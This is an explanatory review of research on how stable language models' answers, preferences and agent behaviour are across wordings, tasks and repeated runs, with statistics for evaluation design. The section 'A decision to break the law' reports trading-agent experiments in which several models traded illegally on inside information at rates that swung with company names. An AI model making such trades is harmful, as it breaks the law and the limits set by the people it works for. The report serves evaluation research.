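The pass rate can also be too lenient, because a model that chooses B at every step produces a flat line and passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but only 58% of its curves had a statistically significant upward trend, the smallest share of any set-up. A flat line may be correct if B is far better or far worse than the alternative at every step, but it gives no evidence that the model noticed the improvement. Overall, the results suggest that most models respond to improvements in the right direction but don't rank closely matched options consistently.

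### The same choice in a different task

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested the same choices in different writing tasks. Five models chose between two options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no writing task. The models could reason briefly before choosing, and each pair appeared in both orders. The study collected more than 1.2 million choices.

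One set of questions compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. Changing the task altered the choices significantly in 37% of 300 tests. For Llama-3.3-70B, the researchers also tried paraphrases and different temperatures:

| Change | Significant results | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Writing task | 22 of 60 | 3 |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 | 1.5 |
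| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 7.5 |

Paraphrases and temperature therefore had no clear effect in this experiment, while the task clearly did.

The second set repeated Mazeika and colleagues' method with 50 outcomes. The rankings from different tasks had an average correlation of 0.96, so the broad order was similar across tasks. But for the average model, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three conditions.

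Trhlik and colleagues also measured how much the ratio between two outcomes' utilities changed across the five conditions. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest ratio was 2.47 times the lowest. That figure would tend to grow with more conditions, just as the gap between the best and worst wordings of a prompt tends to grow with more wordings. The ratio typically differed by a factor of 1.55 between two conditions. These are ratios of utilities, so they aren't directly comparable with a rate such as ten lives for one.

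A change of writing task can justify a different answer, because different readers may call for different choices. A journalist who recommends one country in a newspaper and another to friends can still have firm views. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user wants. But the shifts were not random, since all five models ranked countries of the Global South higher in the video script, and lower with no task, than they did on average. A prompt without a task is therefore one more context, and its results need not match the average of the others.

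### One noisy ordering or several?

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) ask in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* whether a single ordering plus noise can explain a model's contradictory answers. They gave seven open models every pair of items within each of four 50-item lists, using both orders and four wordings. Two lists required judgements about which joke is funnier and which person a runaway car should hit. The other two involved factual comparisons of city populations and isotope half-lives.

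Suppose a model chooses $x$ over $y$ 70% of the time and $y$ over $z$ 80% of the time. If the choices come from one ordering with the same kind of noise on every item, the model should choose $x$ over $z$ at least 80% of the time. In general,

$$p_{xz} \ge \max(p_{xy},\,p_{yz}) \quad\text{if } p_{xy}\ge\tfrac12 \text{ and } p_{yz}\ge\tfrac12.$$

For nearly every model and task, the choices broke this rule by more than sampling noise would explain. They still did when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time.

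Chawla and colleagues go too far in concluding that no single ordering can account for the choices. The rule assumes equal noise on every item, while Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own variance. Suppose a model is unsure how much a horse is worth but sure that $10 is better than $5. It might choose the horse over $10 in 51% of trials, $10 over $5 nearly always, and the horse over $5 in only 64% of trials. These choices break the rule even though the model has a single ordering, with the horse on top.

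A true cycle would be better evidence, since separate variances can't produce one. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chooses to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But 50 people form 19,600 triples, so a single example doesn't show how common such cycles are.

The alternative that Chawla and colleagues propose is that each answer comes from one of several orderings. The model uses ordering $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, and within it item $i$ has a score $\theta_{ik}$. Then

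$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + \frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right],$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the share of choices that are coin tosses. The effective number of orderings is 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. For the car dilemmas it ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and it was 2.57 for choices collected from many people. The method allows at most five orderings and was less accurate in simulations with five, so the figure for DeepSeek is not a reliable count.

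In most cases, the mixture of orderings predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single ordering. The improvement was largest for the car dilemmas and half-lives. It was small or absent for jokes, even though the method found about two or more orderings for several models. The extra orderings may therefore sometimes describe noise.

A model can also produce several orderings without having several sets of values. The method found 4.86 orderings for OLMo 3 7B on city populations, which are a matter of fact, not values. DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver as the third-largest city in two of its orderings and the 41st in its main one, which looks like patchy knowledge. The comparisons also come from separate calls, so they can't show whether a model keeps to one ordering throughout a conversation.

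### How averaging can create a firm preference

An average can look coherent even if the answers behind it conflict. Suppose a town asks a model whether to build a park, a library or a pool, using ten wordings with the same meaning. The model always gives the same ranking for a given wording:

| Number of wordings | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | park | library | pool |
| 4 | pool | library | park |
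| 2 | library | park | pool |

Over all ten wordings, the model prefers the library to the park, the library to the pool, and the park to the pool, each 60% of the time. This gives the ranking library, park, pool, with no cycles, and satisfies Chawla and colleagues' rule. Yet the model puts the library first under only two of the ten wordings.

Mazeika and colleagues' accuracy measure would not reveal the conflict either. It counts any win rate above 50% as a preference, so a utility function that ranks the library highest would predict all three comparisons correctly.

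Running more trials of the same wordings makes the average look even more precise than it is. With 100 trials for each of ten wordings, the library's 60% appears to have a standard error of only 1.5 points, so its lead looks certain. But the standard error is really about 15 points, because extra trials can't make up for having only ten wordings. The average may still be useful for predicting the result under a randomly chosen wording, but it doesn't describe a preference that the model holds under all of them.

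Averaging a model's answers over the two orders of the options can hide a conflict in the same way. If the model always chooses the first option, each option in a pair is chosen 50% of the time, as it would be if the model chose at random.

### Personality questionnaires

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) tested at least 25 models with two personality questionnaires designed for people. One covers five broad traits, such as extraversion, and the other three darker ones, such as narcissism. Together they contain 71 statements, which the models rated from 1 to 5. The researchers used 250 question orders and 100 paraphrases of each statement, mostly at temperature zero.

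Answers varied less in larger models. But even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, the ratings of a statement had an average standard deviation above 0.3. A model that answers 4 in nine runs and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3, so this may mean only an occasional one-point change. The average can also hide a few statements on which a model's ratings vary widely. Some of the stability of larger models may come from more extreme ratings, because a score close to 1 or 5 has less room to vary.

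Reordering the questions had an effect only when the model could see its earlier answers. This effect therefore shows that a model reacts to the conversation so far, as people may do in a survey. Including the earlier answers made models with fewer than 50 billion parameters less consistent and the four larger models more consistent. Paraphrasing added variation beyond that from reordering in those four models but had no clear effect on the smaller ones.

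Instructions to play a character changed the scores more predictably. The teacher character scored higher on positive traits and lower on negative ones, while characters based on psychiatric diagnoses did the reverse. Answers varied less for a Buddhist monk character than for the standard assistant, and more for a character with schizophrenia. Greater variation may be part of playing that character, so it isn't necessarily a failure.

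Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour. Their data don't establish this, because the study compares models with average scores from people, not with people who answer the same questionnaire hundreds of times. Self-ratings may also be weak evidence of how a person or model acts.

### A decision to break the law

Wording can also change what a model does. In one experiment, seven models acted as a stock-trading agent for a struggling company. A colleague passed on inside information, and the agent could trade on it illegally. The testers made 36 variants of the story by changing names, punctuation, layout or wording, and ran each one 300 times at temperature 0.7.

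Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B refused to break the law throughout. The other four models (DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-235B) varied enormously, and three of them went from no violations under some variants to between 70% and 88% under others. Llama's rate depended on the name of the company it worked for:

| Company | Illegal trades |
|---|---|
| Phoenix Asset Management | 88.3% |
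| WhiteStone Inc | 77.3% |
| Granite Capital | 53.0% |
| Meridian Partners | 43.0% |

With 300 trials per name, chance would explain differences of only a few points.

Some of the larger edits changed the meaning. In the original, the tip comes from a reliable source, and a merger will send the stock soaring. In one full rewrite, it comes from a contact, the company will announce an acquisition the next day, and the stock "should" rise. The vaguer source makes the trade less tempting, but the deadline makes it more urgent. A company's shares also often fall when it announces that it is buying another. A careful trader might weigh the two tips differently, so the gap between these versions isn't purely an effect of wording. The amount of rewriting may also contribute, since there is no equally large edit that keeps the meaning to compare against. The company name changes are better evidence,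 because a new name doesn't change the law, the profit or the risk.

### Four readings of an unstable answer

An unstable answer has at least four possible explanations. The model may be *indifferent*, so that small details tip the balance. The question may be *ambiguous*, as when "the best applicant" could mean the most experienced or the most promising. The model may have *several context-dependent dispositions*, each steady in its own setting. Or there may be *no preference* behind the answer, only a response to features such as the letter A. Each predicts a different set of results:

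| Reading | Same prompt repeated | Both orders | New wordings | A further check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | answers split, or one arbitrary choice recurs | choice may follow the position | small edits tip it either way | a slightly better option wins |
| Ambiguous question | answers may split between meanings | same option wins for each meaning | answers depend on the meaning suggested | stating the meaning settles the answer |
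| Context-dependent dispositions | steady within a context | same option wins within a context | paraphrases agree within a context | the context predicts new choices |
| No preference | steady or split | may follow position or change unpredictably | no pattern that relates to the options | improving an option doesn't reliably help it |

Repeats at temperature zero can't distinguish these readings, because greedy decoding makes answers mostly steady under all four. Changing the order or wording also doesn't distinguish indifference from the absence of a preference. The best way to tell those two apart is to improve one option slightly, as Ajayi and colleagues did. An indifferent model should then choose the better option consistently.

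Even this check is imperfect. Someone can have values and still be torn between careers in medicine and music, and remain torn after the hospital offers an extra $100, because the careers are hard to compare.

GPT-4o's answers about lives in different countries fit indifference with a weak tie-breaker. The effects of writing tasks best fit dispositions that vary with context, since five models shifted in the same direction. When a question has a right answer, unstable answers may also reflect patchy knowledge, as in the Denver example.

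Llama's response to company names is harder to classify, because neither ambiguity nor a relevant change of context can explain it. If Llama's reasons for and against the trade are nearly balanced, a name could change the decision, and a higher risk of getting caught should make it trade much less often under every name. If the trading rate barely changed, or changed differently for each name, the choice would have little to do with weighing reasons. A company that lets the model trade faces the same risk under either explanation until someone removes the model's ability to act on such tips.

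## Are larger, newer or reasoning models steadier?

Larger models often handle reworded or misspelled prompts better, but their results don't always vary less when the same prompt is repeated. Newer models have improved less in steadiness than in accuracy. Reasoning before answering improves steadiness on some tests and may reduce it on others. All three comparisons are difficult because a model that is nearly always right can't vary its answers much.

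### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose a model answers a share $a$ of questions correctly on average. Two identical calls can differ in whether they are right on at most

$$2a(1-a)$$

of the questions, and they reach this limit only if every question has the same chance of a right answer. The limit is 42% for a model with 70% accuracy but only 3.9% for one with 98%.

One model might flip between right and wrong on 10% of questions and another on 3%. The second flips less often, but it is at about three quarters of its limit, so its few errors fall almost at random. The first is at about a quarter of its limit, so it mostly fails on the same questions each time, and a user could learn to avoid them. Most users would still prefer the second model because it is more accurate. But to compare steadiness alone, a tester needs models with similar accuracy, or questions that each model gets right about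 equally often.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* accepts that a model capable enough to always be right would also be reliable, but argues that current models are far from that point.

### Newer models

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a database, to carry out tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tests agents based on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest models tested are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and all three companies have since released newer ones. Each agent attempted 165 research and file-handling tasks from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it.

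They measured three kinds of consistency. For outcomes, let $\hat p_t$ be the share of successful attempts at task $t$ and $T$ the number of tasks. The score is

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (2\hat p_t-1)^2.$$

A task scores 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one attempt differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the attempts split three to two.

The second measure compares the mix and order of an agent's actions between attempts. If an agent reads a file, edits it and runs a test, and next time runs the test before editing, the mix is identical but the order score is 0.33. The third measure falls as the money, time and tool calls used vary more between attempts. A standard deviation of half the average gives a score of 0.61.

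The agents were also tested under three kinds of perturbation: five paraphrases of each instruction, changes to data formats and field names, and a 20% chance of tool failure. The robustness score is accuracy under the perturbation divided by the original accuracy, capped at 1. Because accuracy is an average, the score can hide gains and losses that cancel out.

Accuracy rose steadily across releases, while the overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, and the newest models were not reliably more consistent across both benchmarks. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Newer agents were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which tasks they had failed.

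The gap between accuracy and reliability is hard to interpret because the overall reliability score averages several parts, some of which had much less room to improve than others. Most models already scored close to 1 for handling tool failures and changed formats, so those parts could hardly rise. Another part, which compares the agent's stated confidence with its results, depends on accuracy. For example, an agent that always claims to be certain gets a score equal to its accuracy.

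Outcome consistency depends on accuracy, although the paper describes its measures as independent of it. With average accuracy $a$, outcome consistency cannot fall below $(2a-1)^2$, which is 0.04 at 60% accuracy and 0.64 at 90%. Rising accuracy should therefore raise the score once a model succeeds more than half the time. This makes the lack of clear progress in outcome consistency stronger evidence than the slow rise of the overall score.

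Newer models were also not consistently steadier in tests that changed the prompt. In Brittlebench, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost almost as much accuracy under word-level changes as the much older and smaller Llama 3.1-8B.

### Larger models

In the agent study, larger models were generally more robust to perturbations, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent across repeated runs under the same conditions. The study suggests that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. Failure may also explain part of the difference, since an agent that fails a task five times gets the same consistency score as one that succeeds five times.

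In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated typing errors by changing one character in each of 10% of a prompt's words. They either replaced the character with a neighbouring key or swapped it with the character next to it. Adding fillers such as "um" hardly affected accuracy, so extra length doesn't explain the accuracy lost to typing errors. Misspelling a word splits it into unusual tokens, which obscures the word and draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt.

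Swapped characters lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on grade-school arithmetic by 28 percentage points, from 69.8% to 42.0%, and Llama-3.3-70B's by 13 points. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, wrong-key typos lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 11 points and the larger model's by only 1. A ceiling effect can't explain the larger model's smaller losses, because a model that starts with higher accuracy has more room to drop.

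The models also differ in version, and the larger one answered only 100 questions per dataset. In a second sample of 100 arithmetic questions, wrong keys lowered its score by 5 points, compared with 1 point in the first sample. But the gap between the two models is so large that size probably explains much of it.

Some of the arithmetic losses occur because the typo changes the problem itself. Swapping two digits can turn 48 into 84, which usually changes the right answer. Among questions that four smaller models had answered correctly, the answer became wrong 77% of the time when a swap hit a number and 33% of the time when it didn't. Even a more capable model can't recover a number that is no longer in the prompt, so the larger model's own sensitivity may be well below 13 points.

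Pinhanez and colleagues found that larger models answered more consistently across identical runs. The evidence on rewording is mixed. Tosato and colleagues found larger models more consistent when they reworded questionnaires, but *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues in which the standard deviation between prompts rose slightly with size, from 13.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model to 15.6 for the 70-billion-parameter one. These models are old, and a weak model scoring near the minimum has as little room to vary as a strong one near 100%.

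### Reasoning before answering

Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced, with its reasoning setting at "none" and at "high". Accuracy on clean prompts was 90.8% at "none" and 90.5% at "high", so the ceiling affects both about equally. The table shows how many points typing errors lowered accuracy on 100 questions from each dataset. A minus sign means accuracy rose.

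| Dataset | Wrong keys, reasoning off | Wrong keys, reasoning on | Swapped characters, reasoning off | Swapped characters, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 11 | 19 | 1 | 3 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 16 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 6 | 23 | −3 | 8 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 4 | 9 | 15 | 23 |
| Average | 9.3 | 14.7 | 5.0 | 8.7 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage from typing errors, perhaps by carrying an early misreading through more steps. Their sample is too small to establish this. If the answers in each condition were independent, the 95% interval for reasoning's effect on the loss from wrong keys would run from about a 1-point reduction to a 12-point increase. Comparing the answers question by question might narrow the interval. Most of the difference also comes from one dataset, HellaSwag.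 Without it, reasoning adds less than 2 points to the average loss, and on PIQA it reduces the loss.

GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points over 400 questions, far more than chance would produce, so reasoning does not make it immune.

The size of a loss in accuracy can mislead, as results from GPT-4o, an older model, show. When it answered arithmetic questions directly, swapped characters lowered its accuracy from 42% to 40%. When it reasoned step by step, they lowered it from 90% to 70%. Direct answering lost less accuracy, but step-by-step reasoning was right far more often with or without errors. Wrong keys raised the accuracy of direct answers from 42% to 50%, most likely by chance, since results on 100 questions can vary that much.

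Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others in the agent study, but their advantage was smaller in reliability than in accuracy, and they were not clearly more consistent on τ-bench. The comparison may be slightly unfair to them because they ran at their default settings, while the other models ran at temperature zero. In Hanna and Feng's tests with reordered options, reasoning made models less sensitive to order but more variable between identical runs, which may explain why it has no single effect on stability.

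### Training a model to be steady

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer to different versions of a question. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on its own majority answers, so it needs no labelled answers. The model answers each question under 4 to 15 prompt templates. If more than half the answers agree, training makes that answer more likely under every template. It also moves the probabilities from less confident templates towards those from the most confident ones. Training skips questions with no majority answer.

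On 11 classification datasets, training raised the chance that Qwen2.5-3B gave the same answer with two different templates from 66.9% to 78.5%, and raised its average F1 score by 8.9 points. Llama-3.2-3B, also a small model from an older generation, improved by similar amounts. For Qwen, training on the majority answer alone raised agreement just as much, so the more complicated second step added little.

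Some of the gain carried over to prompts that the training did not include. Hejabi and colleagues tested Qwen on unseen templates for four datasets, and it generally improved. When they trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, agreement rose in 64 of 80 combinations, and the average gain across all 80 was 7.5 points. They did not test typing errors, which change a prompt in a very different way than a new template does.

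Sadrieh's master's thesis trains a model with correct answers and changes how it learns from several paraphrases at once. Each paraphrase produces a gradient, which shows how to adjust every parameter. For 57% of the parameters, the gradients from at least two paraphrases had opposite signs, and averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their size.

One of the thesis's two methods, Prompt-TIES, drops the smallest adjustments, finds the prevailing direction and averages only the adjustments in that direction. Suppose four paraphrases produce adjustments of +3, +2, +0.1 and −2 to one parameter. A plain average gives about +0.8, while Prompt-TIES gives +2.5. The other method, Prompt-DARE, drops adjustments at random instead of by size and enlarges the rest to compensate.

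Sadrieh found that the effect of a paraphrase depended heavily on the question across four models from two families. This interaction accounted for 54% of the variation on individual examples, so no single wording could remove most of it. The paper's new methods nearly halved that variation in models where training updated all the parameters, with little loss of accuracy. Two rival methods, which directly penalise differences between paraphrases in the model's outputs or internal representations, made models more consistent on data like the training data but not on the test data. Methods that make models steadier across paraphrases may not make them steadier when the prompt contains typing errors or reordered options.

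#### Equal treatment of different people

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give equally good advice to different people. They started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with newer successors, and built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is black or white, or female or male. In 1,737 of these pairs, that difference should not affect the answer.

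The usual approach is reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores the answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. But the scoring model was biased. It scored the same answer higher 69% of the time when the prompt described a white person instead of a black one, and 74% of the time when the prompt described a man instead of a woman. It also tended to give an answer a higher score when it was paired with the prompt that had produced it, which rewards the model for tailoring its answers to each group.

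Their best method therefore compares answers under the same prompt. Let $x$ be the prompt about a woman, $x'$ the prompt about a man, and $y$ and $y'$ the answers to them. The function $\tau$ swaps words such as "she" and "he", and $\bar r$ is the average score. Training reduces

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\bar r(x,y)-\bar r(x,\tau(y'))\right]^2+\frac{1}{2}\left[\bar r(x',y')-\bar r(x',\tau(y))\right]^2.$$

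The first bracket compares how well the advice given to men and the advice given to women would score if both were addressed to a woman. The second makes the same comparison for a man.

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model more helpful but widened the gap between groups in DiscrimEval's yes-or-no decisions. With the new method, the gap still grew, but more slowly, and the model kept most of the gain in helpfulness. The new method also scored highest for equal treatment in free-text answers to new questions. Training and testing covered the same racial and gender groups, so it is unknown whether the effect extends to other traits, such as age or religion.

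### Steadily wrong, or deaf to differences

Training a model to give the same answer across different wordings can make it more consistent without making it more accurate. Suppose a model answers one question correctly under six of ten wordings and another under four of ten. Training on the majority answer could make it right under all ten wordings of the first question and wrong under all ten of the second. Agreement across wordings would rise to 100%, but accuracy would stay at 50%.

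When Hejabi and colleagues' Llama model judged whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, its agreement also rose, from 59.5% to 65.1%, while its F1 score fell from 35.4 to 29.8. A developer can detect this by checking accuracy as well as agreement, but checking accuracy requires some known correct answers, even if the training requires none.

A model may also become steady by ignoring information it should use. Demir and colleagues tested this by adding training questions in which a person's race or gender does matter, for example because it changes a health risk. They applied the new method only to the pairs where race or gender shouldn't matter. The model then did worse than after ordinary reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions whose right answer required a distinction. The gap in DiscrimEval was also as large as with ordinary training.

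The model kept some ability to adapt. Its free-text answers to questions where the difference mattered stayed close to their original quality, while ordinary training made them worse. Judge models rated the answers, and their ratings of individual answers agreed only moderately.

Forcing the model to use similar words was less effective. One method penalised differences in the probability of each next token and did well on multiple-choice tests. But the model described a job about gender inclusion when asked about the role of a "female change management executive", and general management when asked about a man. An employer who trains a hiring model to ignore names would therefore need to read its full replies, and check that its decision still changes when an applicant lacks a required qualification.

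## How many trials, wordings and test items are needed?

The number of calls a stability test needs depends on how small an effect the tester wants to detect and whether the result has to hold beyond one item and one wording. Thousands of trials with one CV and one prompt give a precise result for that combination but almost no information about other applicants.

### One item

Suppose a model invites Thomas Berger in a share $p$ of $n$ independent trials. The usual 95% margin of error is

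$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a model gives a particular answer in 70% of trials, the 95% margin of error is about 28 percentage points either way after 10 trials and about 9 points after 100. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 900 trials. Halving the margin takes four times as many trials.

This formula fails when the rate is close to 0% or 100%. If a model makes no errors in 100 trials, the formula gives a margin of zero, but a model with a true error rate of 2% would make no errors in 100 trials 13% of the time. It's better to find the highest error rate $f$ that would still leave a 5% chance of no errors in $n$ trials, by solving $(1-f)^n = 0.05$, which gives approximately $3/n$. After 100 trials with no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no errors.

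Comparing two versions of a prompt takes more trials, because both rates are uncertain. The smallest difference that a test has an 80% chance of detecting is about

$$d = (1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of trials per version. The 1.96 is the threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 provides the 80% chance of passing it, which statisticians call the test's *power*. Near $p = 0.5$ the formula gives:

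| Trials per version | Difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 20 | 44 points |
| 100 | 20 points |
| 300 | 11 points |
| 1,600 | 5 points |

The invented CV test at the start had 20 trials per version, so it could reliably detect only enormous effects.

### Items, wordings and runs

A model's score depends partly on which items the test includes, and repeating the prompt can't reveal this *item-sampling noise*. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other 52, and both give the same answers every time, so there is no repeat noise. The lead of two still means little, because either score could easily change by five with a different and equally good set of 100 questions.

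Wang splits the variance of a score into these two parts, repeat noise and item-sampling noise. A stability test also varies the wording, which adds two more. If a tester runs $I$ items under $P$ wordings, with $R$ runs of each combination, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_I^2}{I}+\frac{\sigma_P^2}{P}+\frac{\sigma_{IP}^2}{IP}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{IPR}.$$

$\sigma_I^2$ measures how much the items differ in difficulty, and $\sigma_P^2$ measures how much the average score shifts between wordings. The interaction, $\sigma_{IP}^2$, is large if a wording helps on some items and hurts on others. $\sigma_R^2$ is the noise between repeated runs. Romanou and colleagues' brittleness score combines all of these variances except $\sigma_I^2$. Each term shrinks only with more independent draws of its own kind, so extra runs reduce the last term but not the other three.

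Suppose, as an invented example, that the four variances are 0.12, 0.0009, 0.03 and 0.06. They add up to about 0.21, the variance of a right-or-wrong mark for a model with 70% accuracy. The wording variance of 0.0009 looks negligible, since it gives a standard deviation of only 3 percentage points between wordings. The table shows the standard error of the average score under four designs.

| Design | Calls | Standard error |
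|---|---|---|
| 200 items, 1 wording, 20 runs | 4,000 | 4.1 points |
| 200 items, 20 wordings, 1 run | 4,000 | 2.6 points |
| 800 items, 5 wordings, 1 run | 4,000 | 1.9 points |
| 200 items, each with one of 20 wordings, 1 run | 200 | 3.3 points |

With a single wording, the full 0.0009 variance from wording remains and makes up more than half of the total error variance. Using 20 wordings nearly removes it. Adding more wordings would hardly help, because the 200 items alone leave a standard error of 2.4 points, and reducing that requires new items.

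The last design needs by far the fewest calls. It spreads the 20 wordings over the items, ten items to each wording, and makes one call per item. These 200 calls give a more accurate average than 4,000 calls with one wording. Because each item is tested with only one wording, the tester can't see how it responds to a change of wording, so this design suits measuring an average score but not a flip rate.

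Which terms of the formula apply depends on the claim. If the claim is only about these 200 items, for example because they are the 200 applications the employer has to assess, the item term drops out. The standard error is then 3.3 points with one wording and 0.8 points with 20. If the employer will only ever use one prompt, differences between wordings don't matter, and only adding new items and repeated runs is useful.

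### When repeated runs are worth the money

Two studies seem to give opposite advice about repetition. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, had 16 models solve 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, a practice website whose judge runs each program against hidden tests. Each model tried every problem five times under each of two prompts, mostly at a temperature of 0.3. The researchers then calculated how much the variance of a score would fall if they could repeat each problem forever. Under one wording, this factor is

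$$1+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_I^2}.$$

Its median across models was 1.34, and its maximum was 1.71. Unlimited repetition would therefore narrow a typical confidence interval by 14%, and by 23% at most. The models got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems, so there was little variation for repetition to average out. Zhou and colleagues advise spending most of the budget on more problems.

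Wang, by contrast, studied the difference between two models' scores on the same questions. He finds that repeat noise is usually larger than item-sampling noise, and recommends averaging over many runs. In such a *paired comparison*, a hard question lowers both scores, so most of the variation in difficulty cancels out, but the repeat noise remains because the two models' random errors are independent.

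The invented variances show how both findings can be true. Under one wording, the item variance is $0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15$ and the run variance is 0.06. For one model's score, unlimited repetition reduces the total variance from 0.21 to 0.15 and narrows the interval by 15%. If two such models' chances of success have a correlation of 0.9 across the items, the item variance of the difference between their scores is $2 \times 0.15 \times (1-0.9) = 0.03$, while the run variance doubles to 0.12. Unlimited repetition then reduces the total variance from 0.15 to 0.03 and narrows the interval by 55%.

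Wang illustrates the gain with the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, for models that solve about half of them:

| Method of comparison | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|
| Different questions for each model, one run | 11 points |
| Different questions, many runs averaged | 8 points |
| Same questions, one run | 8 points |
| Same questions, many runs averaged | 2–4 points |

A simple statistical model that fits Wang's data explains the pattern. In it, half the variance of a mark comes from the question and half from repeat noise. Averaging removes the repeat noise and pairing removes the effect of the question, so either alone halves the variance. Together they would remove all of it if exactly the same questions were hard for both language models. In practice, the hard questions differ a little between models, which leaves the 2 to 4 points.

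These figures are thresholds for statistical significance, and a true difference equal to the threshold has only about a 50% chance of being detected. The true difference needed for 80% power ranges from about 16 points at the high end to 3–6 points at the low end.

The balance between item-sampling noise and repeat noise also depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that item-sampling noise was larger at temperature 0.2 and repeat noise was larger at 0.8, though their sum stayed about the same. Zhou and colleagues' low temperature therefore probably contributed to their low figures, which they warn against applying to higher temperatures. They also note that repetition would help more on a test with more problems of medium difficulty. Wang's data cover only tests with right and wrong answers, so the pattern may not hold for ratings or opinions.

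Most perturbation tests are paired comparisons, because they give the same model two versions of each item. Repeated runs are therefore more useful in these tests than Zhou and colleagues' figures suggest, unless the model answers almost deterministically.

Averaging many runs can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. With enough runs, a tester can be sure that one model gets each of 100 questions right 61% of the time and another 60%. Wang adds that the difference would vanish if each model gave its majority answer over many runs, since both would then be right on every true-or-false question. The tester has to decide separately how large a difference must be to matter.

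### When a model does the scoring

If a language model marks the answers, the choice of judge also adds variance. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) extends the formula to include judges and temperatures. The new terms include $\sigma_J^2/J$ for $J$ judges, and the interactions of judges with items and with wordings.

He applied it to 141 replies to prompts from AILuminate, a safety test, with three judges deciding whether each reply was safe. Differences in the judges' general strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average safety score, and their disagreements about particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. Differences between the replies themselves accounted for 20.8%. The wording of the judge's prompt accounted for less than 0.5% on its own, but another 12.4% arose because wording affected the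 judges differently.

Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many calls. The complete design, with five wordings and eight runs, would cut it by only a further 5% and require 120 times as many calls as the simplest design. Three judges are too few to show how much judges in general differ, but the judge-related share stayed between 68% and 83% whichever judge Messing left out.

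On MMLU, which is scored with an answer key instead of a judge, questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and wordings for 2.7%. Repeating every call three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan that first added questions and then wordings. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' result for single scores.

Once the budget was large enough to use all 200 questions in the pool, Messing's plan also had about half the error of a plan that used a single wording and as many questions as possible. Removing 2.7% of the variance can't halve an error. The gain presumably arises because this test treats the score on those 200 questions as the true score, so once all of them have been used, only the wording can cause errors. The gain would be much smaller for a claim about new questions.

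The 2.7% also depends on which wordings Messing counted. He left out a fifth wording, which did not tell the model to answer with a letter, because many of the replies were cut off for length. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share due to wording to 70%, so one faulty prompt can change the plan for how many trials, wordings and test items to use.

Adding data without adding judges can make a result more misleading. Messing ran simulated tests on 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two replies is better. With one judge and one wording, the 95% interval contained the average over all his judges and wordings reasonably often with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. The extra comparisons narrowed the interval around the score from that one judge and wording, which differed slightly from the overall average.

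#### Comparing systems

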